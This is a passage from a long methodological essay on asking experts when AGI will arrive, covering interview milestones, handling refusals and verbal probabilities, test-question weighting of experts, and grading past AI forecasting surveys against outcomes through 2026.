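Another participant, a doctoral student, described AI systems that invent much more efficient ways to train other AI systems, and said, "I expect that to happen within the next one or two years." The student had just given another example, an AI that proposes and tests a new method for a later stage of training, so "that" might refer to either example or both. The student also doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the whole field. This doubt is consistent with the forecast if more efficient training needs no such idea, or if the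 models improve quickly. An interviewer could have asked the student to clarify, but a later reader of the transcript has to guess.

A general weakness of the method is that it relies on interpreting transcripts. Field worked alone to identify the themes, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants by, for example, whether they saw a clear path. Nobody calculated how often a second reader would have agreed. Before the conversation ends, the interviewer can read back the event, the deadline and the likelihood for the expert to correct, so that the date isn't left to interpretation.

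Field and colleagues mention two smaller studies that came closer to asking about timing. Owen interviewed eight researchers in 2024 about the tasks in AI research and when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers about a hypothetical future in which AI had already automated AI research, focusing on what would hold progress back. These samples are too small for an average date to mean much, but the researchers' reasons are worth reading.

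The milestones may be the most useful material in the 25 interviews. One professor suggested an AI that writes 10,000 lines of code with every line correct. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested one that trains a modest language model by itself, even unreliably. Such milestones are much easier to judge than AGI. A forecaster can set a deadline for each and ask experts whether they would be surprised if it were met, as doctors are asked about their patients.

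### What AI won't do in two years

Experts who won't estimate when AGI will arrive may still be willing to name things AI won't do soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, tried this at a 2017 conference where a panel of prominent researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could not manage in the next two years. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published that October, he recalls a silence, followed by two tentative answers.

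One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other concerned Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. AI systems had recently been right 50% to 60% of the time, and the panellist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80% or 90% within two years.

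Both answers seem to have held up. Yudkowsky reported a surprising improvement on Winograd schemas within months of the conference, but it fell short of 80%. In February 2019, just after the two years had run out, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71%. The best systems were at about 90% by the end of that year, so the panellist was right by less than a year. Loading a dishwasher remained difficult for much longer. The Institute's slow scenario for 2030 has robots that load and unload one in some homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Some people think that scenario is too ambitious. Bouchard points out that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot.

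Two feats that experts suggested together in 2017 turned out to be many years apart. Anyone who had averaged them into a general sense of how far AI had to go would have been wrong about both.

Yudkowsky thought the silence more revealing than the answers. The panellists had been sure that AGI was decades away, but found they could predict little when he asked for something specific. He has a point, but the two don't quite contradict each other. A builder can be certain that a cathedral won't be finished this year without knowing which window will go in next month. The question also asked for the *least* impressive feat, so the panellists had to name something they were only just sure about, in front of an audience. They could have named something much harder, such as replacing every surgeon, but that would have been a poor answer.

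The answer also limits how early AGI could arrive, as the answer about surgery did for full automation. If AGI by definition includes being able to empty a dishwasher, an expert who rules out that ability until 2019 also rules out AGI until then. Her answer doesn't cover 2020. That may be enough for a company choosing next year's software, but the ministry planning for 2030 needs to ask about a later deadline.

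Answers are hard to compare when each expert chooses her own feat, and a shared measure would fix this. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. An expert who dislikes numbers could instead say whether she would rule out eight hours by December.

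### How far a field has come

Some experts would rather discuss past progress than the future. Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years, as a percentage of the distance from where it had started. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. The question is appealing because experts have watched those 20 years and don't need to predict anything.

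The forecaster then does the predicting. If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

of which 20 have gone, leaving 380. At 10%, the remaining time is 180 years.

All of this depends on the constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles every d years. The distance covered after t years is then proportional to 2^(t/d) − 1. The full distance is 20 times what the subfield covered in the first 20 years, so the total time T satisfies

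2^(T/d) − 1 = 20 × (2^(20/d) − 1)

Subtracting the 20 years already gone gives the time left.

| Pace of progress | Years left after covering 5% in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Constant | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 9 |

The same "5%" is compatible with reaching human-level ability in nine years, in 380 years, or even later if the last part of the distance is the hardest.

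A single jump in pace matters much less than continued acceleration. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would soon triple in pace, with as much progress in two years as between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, though the superforecasters' figure apparently rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If Hanson's subfield tripled its pace tomorrow and then held it steady, the 380 years would still only fall to 127.

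Hanson's respondents had seen little acceleration, so a constant pace was a fair reading of their answers. But in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 67% of respondents said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said slower. Their median career was six years long, and those years included the rapid early successes of deep learning. Many of Hanson's respondents were looking back on the two decades before that.

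The forecaster can ask about acceleration directly. If a researcher says that her subfield has covered five percentage points in 20 years, the forecaster can ask how many of them came in the last ten. If she says four, the second decade was four times as productive as the first, so the pace doubled every five years. If the pace kept doubling at that rate, the remaining 95 points would take about 21 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. She may well reject both dates, and her reason for rejecting them is probably more useful than either date.

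Even a good extrapolation covers only one subfield. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest subfield needed for any of them. A researcher in a fast-moving subfield could forecast its progress correctly and still predict HLMI far too early.

### Putting the questions to work

Here is how the formats do on the tests for a usable answer.

| Format | Can experts be compared? | Can the answer turn out wrong? | Could it change a decision? |
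|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that scaling is unlikely to work | Yes | Only if AGI arrives and people agree on how | About which research to fund, rarely about when to prepare |
| Choosing a scenario for 2030 | Yes | Yes, if somebody has agreed to judge it | Yes, if the plans for each scenario differ |
| Predicting the panel's votes | Yes | Yes, by counting them | Only if the panel's opinion matters |
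| Interview | Rarely | Only where the expert gives a deadline | Yes, by showing what to watch for |
| Naming a feat AI won't manage in two years | Not if each expert names her own | Yes, and soon | For short plans |
| Judging past progress | Only within a subfield | No, because nobody can measure the distance | Only with an assumption about pace |

Asking experts to name a feat AI can't achieve produces the claims that are easiest to prove wrong, but those claims are hard to compare. Interviews produce good milestones but no deadlines. A forecaster can combine the two methods by first interviewing a few experts and listing every milestone they mention and every feat they think is out of reach. She then defines each one carefully, adds the same two or three deadlines to all of them, and asks a larger group whether each will happen by each deadline. They answer yes, no or "can't say", so nobody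 has to state a probability, and some of the answers can be checked within a couple of years.

The list should include a few milestones that the sceptics chose. A researcher who has named the achievement that would change her mind will find it harder to dismiss when it happens, and if it hasn't happened by the deadline, the optimists will have to explain why.

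## Combining numbers, words and refusals

A forecaster who lets experts answer in their own way may get a probability curve from one, a range from another, the word "unlikely" from a third and a refusal from a fourth. If she averages the numbers and leaves the other answers to a footnote, the average represents only the experts who were willing to give numbers, and they may expect AGI much earlier or much later than the rest.

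### How far missing answers could move a median

Only 20 of the 37 experts Kruel interviewed answered in full, so the median 50% date of 2035 for human-level AI covers only those 20. AI Impacts doesn't say why the other 17 didn't give full answers. The forecasts are about fifteen years old and now only of historical interest, but incomplete answers like these are typical.

The median of 37 answers is the 19th in date order. If the 17 missing people all expected later dates than anyone who answered, the median would be the 19th of the 20 known dates. If they all expected earlier dates, they would fill the first 17 places, and the median would be the second known date. A later dataset of AI predictions narrows this range by including seven more of the interviews, which had enough detail for its purposes.

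| Answers used | Missing | If the missing dates are all earlier | If they are all later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 2nd of 20 | 19th of 20 |
| 27 | 10 | 9th of 27 | 19th of 27 |

The same reasoning works for any date. About ten of the 20 put their 50% year at 2035 or earlier, so the share of all 37 who would have done so is between about 10/37 and 27/37, or 27% and 73%. If two more of Kruel's experts had refused, leaving 18 answers, more than half the group would have been missing, and the median of the 37 could have been any date.

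The people who refused are unlikely to all hold extreme views, so the truth is probably well inside these limits. There is some evidence about which side of 2035 it falls on. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares dates people volunteered in public with dates similar people gave in surveys. The survey dates were later in about half of the comparisons, and the overall difference was around a decade. This may be because people with surprising views are keener to announce them. If so, reluctant experts will tend to expect later dates than eager ones. This is only weak evidence about Kruel's 17, because he chose which experts to write to, although he also posted answers from people who asked him to.

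Who refuses also matters. Among Kruel's interviewees, the median was 2031 for researchers working on AGI and 2062 for other AI researchers. If the second group refused more often, 2035 is too early for the 37 as a whole. A forecaster can check this by counting the refusals in each group.

### What people say when they decline

Many experts who leave the boxes blank still say something about timing. Kruel published his interviewees' replies, and eleven of them make a useful small panel. Seven gave a 50% date: 2020, 2026, 2030, 2032, 2052, about 2111 and 2200. Their median is 2032. The other four answered in their own ways:

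- John Tromp, a computer scientist, wouldn't look beyond his own lifetime, which he put at about 40 more years. Within it he expected computers to be good only at well-defined, specialised tasks. His 50% date is therefore later than about 2051.
- Michael Dyer, a professor of computer science, declined to give percentages. He recalled that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI before mid-century, and thought this at least 50 years too early.
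- Peter Gacs, who studies the theory of computation, considered only the 90% date and said at least 80 more years. That leaves his 50% date unknown.
- Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, called the question unanswerable, because intelligence doesn't come in levels. He added that an accurate copy of a human being would never exist.

The median of eleven answers is the sixth. Here is how far it could move, depending on what the forecaster does with these four.

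| Treatment of the four | Earliest possible median | Latest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| All missing | 2026 | About 2111 |
| Tromp and Dyer coded as late | 2032 | About 2111 |
| Hayes also coded as "never" | About 2051 | About 2111 |

Ignoring all four gives 2032, which is now the earliest date the panel could have, as long as Tromp and Dyer meant what they said. Coding Hayes as "never" pushes the earliest date back by another 19 years. That coding would be a mistake, or at least a stretch, because he said "never" about an artificial person and said the actual question made no sense. The forecaster should list him as rejecting the question and show the result both ways.

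Some people drop out before the interview. Kruel's email is reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). In it he asked for permission to publish the answers, which was bound to deter anyone afraid of being quoted. He printed eleven more replies, without names, from people who declined to answer or to appear in public. One worked for a company whose policies forbade it. Another was a roboticist who avoided speculation. A third supported asking experts for probabilities, but felt too ill-informed to give any publicly and might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". Others thought that nobody could usefully estimate the date, or that a fair answer would take a short essay.

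These eleven are probably not among the 37. If they aren't, at least 28 of the 48 people, more than half, gave no full answer, so the 20 full answers put no limit on the median for all 48. A survey should therefore report how many people it invited as well as how many replied.

### Coding a statement as a date

Placing Tromp after 2051 is an example of coding, which means turning a statement into a form that the forecaster can count. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, did this on a larger scale. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, had assembled 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Only 95 of them, or 37%, included a timeline. Armstrong went through the 95 and reduced each to a single year for human-level AI, using these rules:

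1. If the statement gives a year with a 50% likelihood, take that year.
2. If it gives a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
3. If it reports the views of several experts, take the median expert.
4. If it gives a date only for a lesser AI or for a superintelligent one, use that date without adjusting it.

Armstrong still had to use his judgement to interpret some statements. A 2012 prediction that AI would arrive "during this century" could be read as a range, with its midpoint in 2056, or as an end date of 2100. "Within thirty years" could likewise mean 2027 or 2042. He read extracts from the original papers to help him decide.

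Armstrong coded all the statements himself, with no second reader to check his judgements. In *ai timeline prediction data*, he invited other people to code the statements too. He published a version of the data without his own dates, so that they wouldn't influence anyone, and asked people to decide on their rules before they began.

AI Impacts later coded the predictions differently. For each statement, it recorded the latest year in which the statement implies AI is less likely than not to exist, and the earliest year in which the statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist. Many statements give only one of these years.

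| Statement | Less likely than not until | More likely than not from |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080 | – |
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" | – | 3000 |

This fits the method for missing answers well, since a statement like the one about 2080 only places the speaker's expectation on one side of a date. But somebody could mistake these limits for estimates. The person who mentioned the year 3000 may expect AI very soon. AI Impacts makes a similar point about survey questions. An expert who expects AI by 2020 will say yes when asked about 2060, and a coder who sees only that answer will record 2060.

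AI Impacts also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, summaries of whole surveys, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and added a few that were missing, which left 65 predictions. On the cleaned data, Armstrong's rule gives a median of 2030. The other rule gives medians of 2033 for "less likely than not until" and 2037 for "more likely than not from". So the median moved by only three to seven years. The means moved much further, from 2046 to 2067, because a few remote dates dominate them.

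The choice of rule can also change the date assigned to a single statement by decades. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but Armstrong's rule could put them 50 years apart if he read the second as a range. These comparisons don't measure how often two people applying the *same* rule would disagree. To measure that, a forecaster needs two coders who work separately. She can then report how often they agreed that a statement was usable and, where both gave a date, the typical gap in years between their dates.

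Coders can also make plain mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Somebody had apparently taken this to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil was counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which Grace could make only because they had published the data.

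A language model could do the first round of coding much faster than a person. The forecaster can test it as she would test a second coder, by giving the model and two people the same 50 statements. If the two people's dates typically differ by three years and the model's differ from theirs by four, the model is doing nearly as well as a third person would. If the model's dates differ from theirs by twenty years, she should read the statements herself.

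Probability words need a harder test, in which some of the statements come from experts who have separately said what number they had in mind. If the model turns "unlikely" into 25%, most readers may agree, but the expert who wrote the word may have meant 10%, since people use these words so differently. Without such statements, agreement between the model and other readers shows only that they interpret the words the same way.

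### Two forecasts of "likely"

Someone who doesn't code the words will combine them by intuition, and people do this badly. *Combining Probability Forecasts*, by Mislavsky and Gaertig, reports eight studies with 7,334 participants, which found that people combine words and numbers differently. When two advisers both gave a probability in the sixties for a rise in a share price, most people settled on a probability in the same range. When both advisers said "likely", people tended to conclude "very likely", as if the second forecast added to the first.

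In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre suspected that this depended on the direction of a phrase. "There is a chance" draws attention to the event happening and "it is not completely certain" to its not happening, though people take the second to mean a higher probability (52% on average, against 42%). In their first study, 597 people rated how likely a share was to rise, from 1 to 10, after hearing one analyst and again after hearing a second say exactly the same thing.

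| What both analysts said | Average change after the second |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | +0.55 |
| 60–70% | +0.50 |
| "A chance" | +0.86 |
| "Rather likely" | +1.01 |
| "Rather unlikely" | −0.66 |
| "Not completely certain" | −0.52 |

The positive phrases raised people's ratings and the negative ones lowered them, whatever probability the phrases conveyed. Even two numerical forecasts of 30–40% raised the rating a little, which Mislavsky and Gaertig had not consistently found.

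The same thing happened when the analysts used different phrases. In another of the studies, people who heard "a chance" about one company and "rather likely" about another gave probabilities averaging 50%, while people who heard both phrases about a single company gave it 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the corresponding averages were 40% and 33%. People also thought that analysts broadly agreed when they used two different phrases that pointed in the same direction, but not when they gave 30–40% and 60–70%. Members of a panel who report in words may therefore seem to agree more than they do.

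It isn't always wrong to end up more confident than either adviser. Suppose two experts both start by giving AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each then sees separate evidence that raises her probability to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 9/4. If the two pieces really are independent, somebody who hears from both experts should multiply by both:

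1/9 × 9/4 × 9/4 = 9/16

Those odds correspond to a probability of 36%. Two experts who each call AGI "unlikely" therefore give the listener reason to think it more likely than either of them does, whereas people in the experiments took two such judgements as a reason to think an event less likely. If both experts had seen the same evidence, the probability would stay at 20%.

This doesn't justify the judgement of the people who turned "likely" into "very likely". Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, a summary of Mislavsky and Gaertig's research, says they are unlikely to have thought that a second verbal forecast gave them more new information. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any. Strueder and Windschitl, psychologists at the University of Iowa, point out that people combining numbers often fail to account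 for whether their advisers are independent. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same models, so an average is usually the safer choice for a panel of them.

Averaging probability words is difficult. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, gave people sets of four probabilities to average and multiply. Across four experiments, people, including intelligence analysts, were less accurate and less consistent with words than with exact numbers, partly because those given exact numbers were more likely to calculate and less likely to guess. In the last experiment, ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" worked no better than words. Printing a range beside each word helps readers understand a single forecast, but they will still struggle to combine ten forecasts, so the forecaster should do the calculation for them.

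### A report that includes everybody

Answers in different formats can be combined only if they refer to the same deadline. Suppose a forecaster wants to combine twelve experts' views on whether AGI will exist by the end of 2040. Five have drawn curves, so she reads the probability at that date from each curve. Two have given probability ranges. Three have chosen terms from Directive 203's list, and she uses the published range for each term. Two have declined. She averages the lower figures and the upper figures separately, as Kriegler and colleagues did for tipping points, and counts an exact number as both a lower and an upper figure.

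| Kind of answer | Experts | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 5 | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% | 27% |
| Ranges | 2 | 10–30%, 20–60% | 15–45% |
| Coded words | 3 | Very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), likely (55–80%) | 27–48% |
| Everyone who answered | 10 | | 25–37% |
| Declined | 2 | One has no data, one rejects the question | – |
| Whole panel, with refusals at 0–100% | 12 | | 20–48% |

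The separate rows come first because a pooled range such as "25–37%" can hide a difference between the groups. If the experts who used words seem far more optimistic than those who used numbers, the two groups may really disagree, or the published ranges may not match what the experts meant by their words.

The bottom row shows how much the refusals could matter, not what the two experts believe. The expert with no data might have a probability if pressed, but the expert who rejects the question has no number for the forecaster to fill in. The table therefore gives the reason for each refusal.

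The most important thing to print beside the table is the exact question, including any condition. Kruel told his experts to assume favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe, and one of them, Kevin Korb, answered but called the assumptions unrealistic. The forecaster should also print the coding rule, how much two coders disagreed, how many people she approached, and each expert's own words next to the code she gave them.

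The refusals may not affect the decision. A ministry that would prepare for AGI by 2040 if the chance were above 10% can act on this panel's average, because even the whole-panel range starts at 20%. The lower end would fall below 10% only if at least fifteen experts had refused, instead of two, and all of them privately thought the chance was zero. If the ministry's threshold were 30%, the ten answers alone would not settle the decision, and the forecaster would do better to go back to the experts with the widest ranges than to the two who declined.

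## Checking timing judgements when few have come due

A ministry that reads "20–48% for AGI by 2040" will want to know how often these experts have been right before. Doctors can find out within months how good their forecasts were, but AI experts have made far fewer forecasts that can be scored yet, and a short record is compatible with almost any level of skill.

### Seven out of ten

Suppose an expert has answered ten yes-or-no questions about AI and got seven right. Her true accuracy, meaning the share she would get right over a very long run of such questions, could be far from 70%. The 95% exact interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Someone whose true accuracy is 35% would get seven or more right about 2.5% of the time, and someone whose true accuracy is 93% would get seven or fewer right about as often. The interval narrows slowly as the number of questions she has answered grows.

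| Right answers | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| 14 of 20 | 46–88% |
| 35 of 50 | 55–82% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–79% |

Someone who tosses a coin for each answer gets at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, so three or four people in a panel of 20 coin-tossers would be expected to do at least as well as this expert.

The intervals also assume that the questions are independent, and questions about one subject rarely are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. Forecasters had underestimated progress on all four AI tests and overestimated it on both climate technologies, green hydrogen and carbon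 dioxide capture from the air. Here are the average probabilities they had given to the results AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

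If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. If all four depended on how fast AI was improving, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, and the superforecasters would have made one bad guess about the pace of AI rather than four separate bad forecasts.

A rough formula gives the number of independent forecasts that a related set is worth. If r is the correlation between the errors on any two of n questions, the set is worth

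n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or fewer than two.

The forecasts that come due first are also unrepresentative. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this point about an ongoing test of AI forecasters, in which the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the point is sound. Timing judgements have a further problem, because a forecast that something will happen by 2035 can come true in 2028 but can't fail until 2035 ends. A count of such forecasts in 2030 would include those that had already come true but none of the failures.

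### Test questions with known answers

When the real question won't come due for years, a forecaster can ask other questions whose answers she can look up. Roger Cooke built a method around this, usually called the Classical Model, which Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain in detail:

1. The analyst chooses test questions, or "seed" questions. She knows the answers or soon will, and the experts don't.
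2. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
3. The analyst works out two scores. One measures whether the true values fall between the expert's percentiles as often as they should, and the other measures how informative her ranges are.
4. The two scores together set how much weight the expert gets when the analyst combines everyone's answers to the real question.

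If an expert is well calibrated, about two of the true values on 20 test questions should fall outside her 5% and 95% marks, and six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. On ten questions, three or more would fall outside about 7% of the time, so a good expert can look poorly calibrated on a short test.

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by subject and by whether the answer exists yet. This table gives invented examples for a panel on AGI.

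| | Answer still to come | Answer exists, but the experts haven't seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Best: next month's results on an AI test | Reasonable: an AI company's unpublished results |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: next quarter's sales of AI chips | Last resort: a confidential report on factory robots |

They also want test questions in exactly the same format as the real one. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities, and vice versa. This advice suits an expert who refuses to give numbers. If she will only call AGI by 2035 "unlikely", the forecaster can have her answer 20 test questions using the same list of words, then count how many of the events she called "unlikely" happened.

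Cooke's method assumes that experts' performance on the test questions predicts their performance on the real one, and the evidence for this is mixed. Hanea and Nane report that weighting experts by performance captures uncertainty better than equal weighting, but that equal weights often do well when only a best estimate matters. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well experts can apply their knowledge to adjacent subjects, and that some specialists reject the method. An analyst can check part of the assumption by calculating weights from half of the test questions and seeing whether they improve the panel's answers to the other half. Because both halves contain only short-range questions, this doesn't test whether the weights improve answers to longer-range ones.

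The 2022 tournament shows how little a short-range record may settle. People's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, such as the chance of human extinction by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run much as everybody else did, so picking them out wouldn't have told anyone which view to believe. This doesn't mean that accurate people are bad at long-range forecasting, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

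### Indicators agreed in advance

A forecaster can also ask what an expert expects to see on the way to AGI, and check whether it happens. The indicator should be much more likely to appear if the expert is wrong than if she is right. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study in which people estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in pace, includes a weak indicator and a stronger one. Experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from seeing AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI to master it by 2027. The superforecasters would have learned much more from seeing AI succeed at month-long research projects, although the experts would hardly have changed their forecasts.

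The arithmetic is simple. Seeing a result multiplies the odds of AGI by 2035 by

P(result, if AGI comes by 2035) ÷ P(result, if it doesn't)

Take an expert who starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| Indicator | Chance if AGI comes by 2035 | Chance if it doesn't | Her new probability if she sees it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that everyone expects | 90% | 85% | 21% | 14% |
| One that separates the two cases | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

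An expert who won't give these figures can instead say whether the result would surprise her if AGI were five years away, and whether it would surprise her if AGI were fifty years away. With a good indicator, the result would surprise her only in the fifty-year case.

It matters that she agrees beforehand to the indicator and how it will be measured. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The reasons for the move included results from new models and a switch to a new version of METR's measure of task length, so part of it came from the change of measure.

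### Asking the same thing twice

Two answers from one expert can show that something is wrong before either comes due. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey right afterwards, the median was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The AI experts' figure fell from 46% by 2050 to 20% by 2070. A later deadline can't lower the probability of the same event, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the Institute, shows that the two questions described slightly different events. The second defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as much as that would. More than twice as many superforecasters also answered the second question. These differences may explain the fall, or people may have had no settled view to report.

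The spring 2026 panel's forecasts can be checked in a similar way. The median expert forecast that task length at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by December, which is 1.2 doublings in about eight months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the length would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. That is another 1.2 doublings, but over at least three years. The experts may have foreseen a sharp slowdown, or few of them may have compared their two answers.

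Consistency checks like these catch confused answers, but an expert can pass them and still be wrong about timing. In the studies that Wright, Bolger and Rowe describe, people whose probabilities were more consistent with one another were no better calibrated.

### The 2016 and 2022 panels

AI Impacts has asked researchers about dozens of smaller milestones as well as HLMI, and some of the milestone forecasts have come due. In June 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The argument over them shows how hard it is to interpret a forecasting record.

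The 2016 panel of 352 experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened and found that six milestones had come early and six were late. The only miss outside the panel's 90% range was the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still couldn't beat the best humans. He called the overall result "just right", then gave several reasons to doubt it.

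His own table contains another. The panel had expected nine of the 32 milestones before 2023. None of those nine came early, and five hadn't happened. All six early arrivals were among the 15 milestones that the panel had predicted for 2026, and the other nine of those 15 couldn't yet count as late. The even split therefore combined a group of forecasts that had proved too optimistic with the early arrivals from a group that wasn't yet due. The rest of that second group falls due at the end of 2026, when somebody could grade the panel properly.

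The 2022 panel looks much worse, with nine milestones early and none late. Again, none could have been late, because the panel's earliest date was 2024. But the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. With a well-calibrated panel, that should happen for no more than about three milestones in 32.

Three of the nine milestones had happened before the survey went out, so they accidentally tested the panel's judgement. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. Alexander answers this objection with five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away and that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed.

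He suspects that many people answer with a number of years that sounds right, such as "about six years", whenever they are asked. A panel that did this would seem wise in 2016 and foolish in 2022, even though its answer had stayed the same. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted milestone date moved three years later, half the shift expected if people had kept giving the same number of years.

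Graders also disagree about what was forecast and when it happened. Alexander dates AI writing simple Python programs to 2021 and says the 2022 panel expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that the panel expected it around 2027 and that AI perhaps managed it in 2023. In both accounts, the panel's forecast was four years too late.

### Forecasts for 2026

More recent forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert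 "is substantially underestimating" progress.

The fullest scoring so far is in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in late October. Todd is on the panel, so he is grading his own answers along with everyone else's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey |
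| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

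The first row is less certain than it looks. A reader of the Institute's article noted that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts expected two right answers and GPT-5.2 got five. The exact confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from 12% to 62%. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, while the Institute gives 33%, a difference of three problems.

The most dramatic miss is in the newest AI Impacts survey. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. If the proof holds, the forecast was about 28 years too late. But this is only one milestone, and a striking one that suits Todd's argument. Somebody would have to grade the survey's other milestones before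 calling the whole survey a failure.

Some forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to be 88% by the end of 2025, and it was 81%. But even a specialist's forecasts can soon look wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher says that forecasts she made on 14 January 2026 about AI's programming ability that year felt much too conservative a month later.

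### From a missed benchmark to an AGI date

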